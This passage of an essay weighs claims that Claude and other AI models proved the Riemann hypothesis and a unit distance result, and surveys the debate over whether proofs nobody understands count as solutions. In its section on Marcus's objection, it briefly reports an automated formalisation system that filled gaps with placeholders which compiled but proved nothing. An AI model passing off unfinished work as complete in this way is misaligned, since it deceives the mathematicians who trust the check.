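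Checking Alpöge's code reveals little about how he and Claude found the proof, because the code contains the finished argument but not the failed attempts or a record of who proposed each idea. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had worked with Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, so the enormous length of the original isn't good evidence of brute force.

### Marcus's objection

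In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that many people have misunderstood the result. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof without a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Alpöge and Claude also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics written by many people over several years. Marcus doubts that the method will carry over to medicine and business because they have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that led to little else.

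There is some evidence that Claude needed the guidance. Anthropic reports that in August, Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when an employee asked it to, although the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function as a by-product. But one failure in August is weak evidence about what the best models could do in November.

Marcus's argument doesn't explain the unit distance proof. Gowers writes that nobody intervened after giving the model the problem. Lean is also very unlikely to have helped, because its library lacked the necessary number theory. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two later attempts to formalise the proof. In one, an automated system filled the gaps with placeholders that compiled but proved nothing. The other succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results it needed.

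Most of OpenAI's October results also came from a single prompt, so they didn't need months of guidance. The October results are weaker evidence against the point about formal tools, because OpenAI released many of them with Lean code.

The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't fit the unit distance result well either. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Park notes that OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus also wrote that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof. By the end of the month, according to McBurnett, the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields, although its result depended on three published theorems that Axiom had not formalised.

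Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Even a model that works without Lean has probably learned from many problems with checkable answers, and such problems are scarcer in medicine or business. This affects where models can learn to reason well, but it doesn't show that they fail to reason in mathematics. Alpöge's guidance doesn't show that either, since a doctoral student who follows a supervisor's plan still has to reason about the steps.

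### Proofs that nobody understands

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that AI has not really solved some of these problems. They were responding to OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use.

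In the past, a very complicated logical proof usually came with an understanding of its main ideas, because nobody could write the proof without first understanding them. AI can now produce one without the other. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs both, and that a Lean certificate with no intelligible proof is therefore only an answer.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* adds that proofs are special because they provide a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, any mathematician can check the argument alone.

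De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than certainty. But under their definition, if mathematicians came to understand the Riemann proof next year, the Lean code would become part of a genuine proof even if nobody had changed a line of it. It is more natural to say that the code was a proof from the start and that people later understood it. They could reply that solving a problem is a community's achievement, but then much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "solution".

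It is also unclear who has to understand a proof. Gowers lacked the background to assess the unit distance proof in detail. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major twentieth-century theorem, takes up thousands of journal pages that few people, if any, have read in full. A mathematician can believe a Lean proof without taking another mathematician's word for it, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check, as Rubinstein did. They still have to trust the checking program, but De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already rely on results they haven't checked themselves.

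A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof, so calling the triumph "empty" is too strong. Gary Miller's 1970s test for prime numbers is guaranteed to work if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. With a later improvement, it needs at most about 106,000 simple checks for a 100-digit number. Alpöge's code also proves the generalised form, so mathematicians now know that the guarantee holds.

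The unit distance proof meets De Toffoli and Duede's standard anyway. Victor Wang estimates that a student with one or two semesters of graduate number theory could follow the simplified version. Sawin understood the method well enough to explain why it runs into serious obstacles with the distinct distances problem. A prime factor p that at least doubles the number of directions in the unit distance problem gives an improvement in the distinct distances problem by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, or 1.01 when p is 101.

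Even so, whether people understand a proof doesn't show how a model found it. A model could reach an unreadable proof through sound inferences, or copy a clear one from a textbook.

Terence Tao makes a more practical distinction, between generating proofs and digesting them. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and making it part of the standard theory. AI has greatly accelerated the first two, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can digest them. He thinks mathematicians should give less credit for finding a proof first and more for the later stages.

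In August, before the Riemann proof, Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain. He would call such a proof incomplete, and he proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He thus asks for much of what De Toffoli and Duede want, while still treating the theorem as established.

Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. An unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows where a human author struggled, and so where a reader should slow down. AI editing can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

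Mathematicians began working to understand the Riemann proof within days, often with AI. Rubinstein followed his 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened version, and McBurnett also describes a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that specifies which steps it does not verify. But this work had only begun when Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

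For now, the unit distance proof is better evidence about how models reason than the proof of the far more famous Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can compare the steps of the unit distance proof with earlier work and discuss how surprising each was. They don't yet know which steps of the Riemann proof matter most, and once they do, they will still have to separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's.
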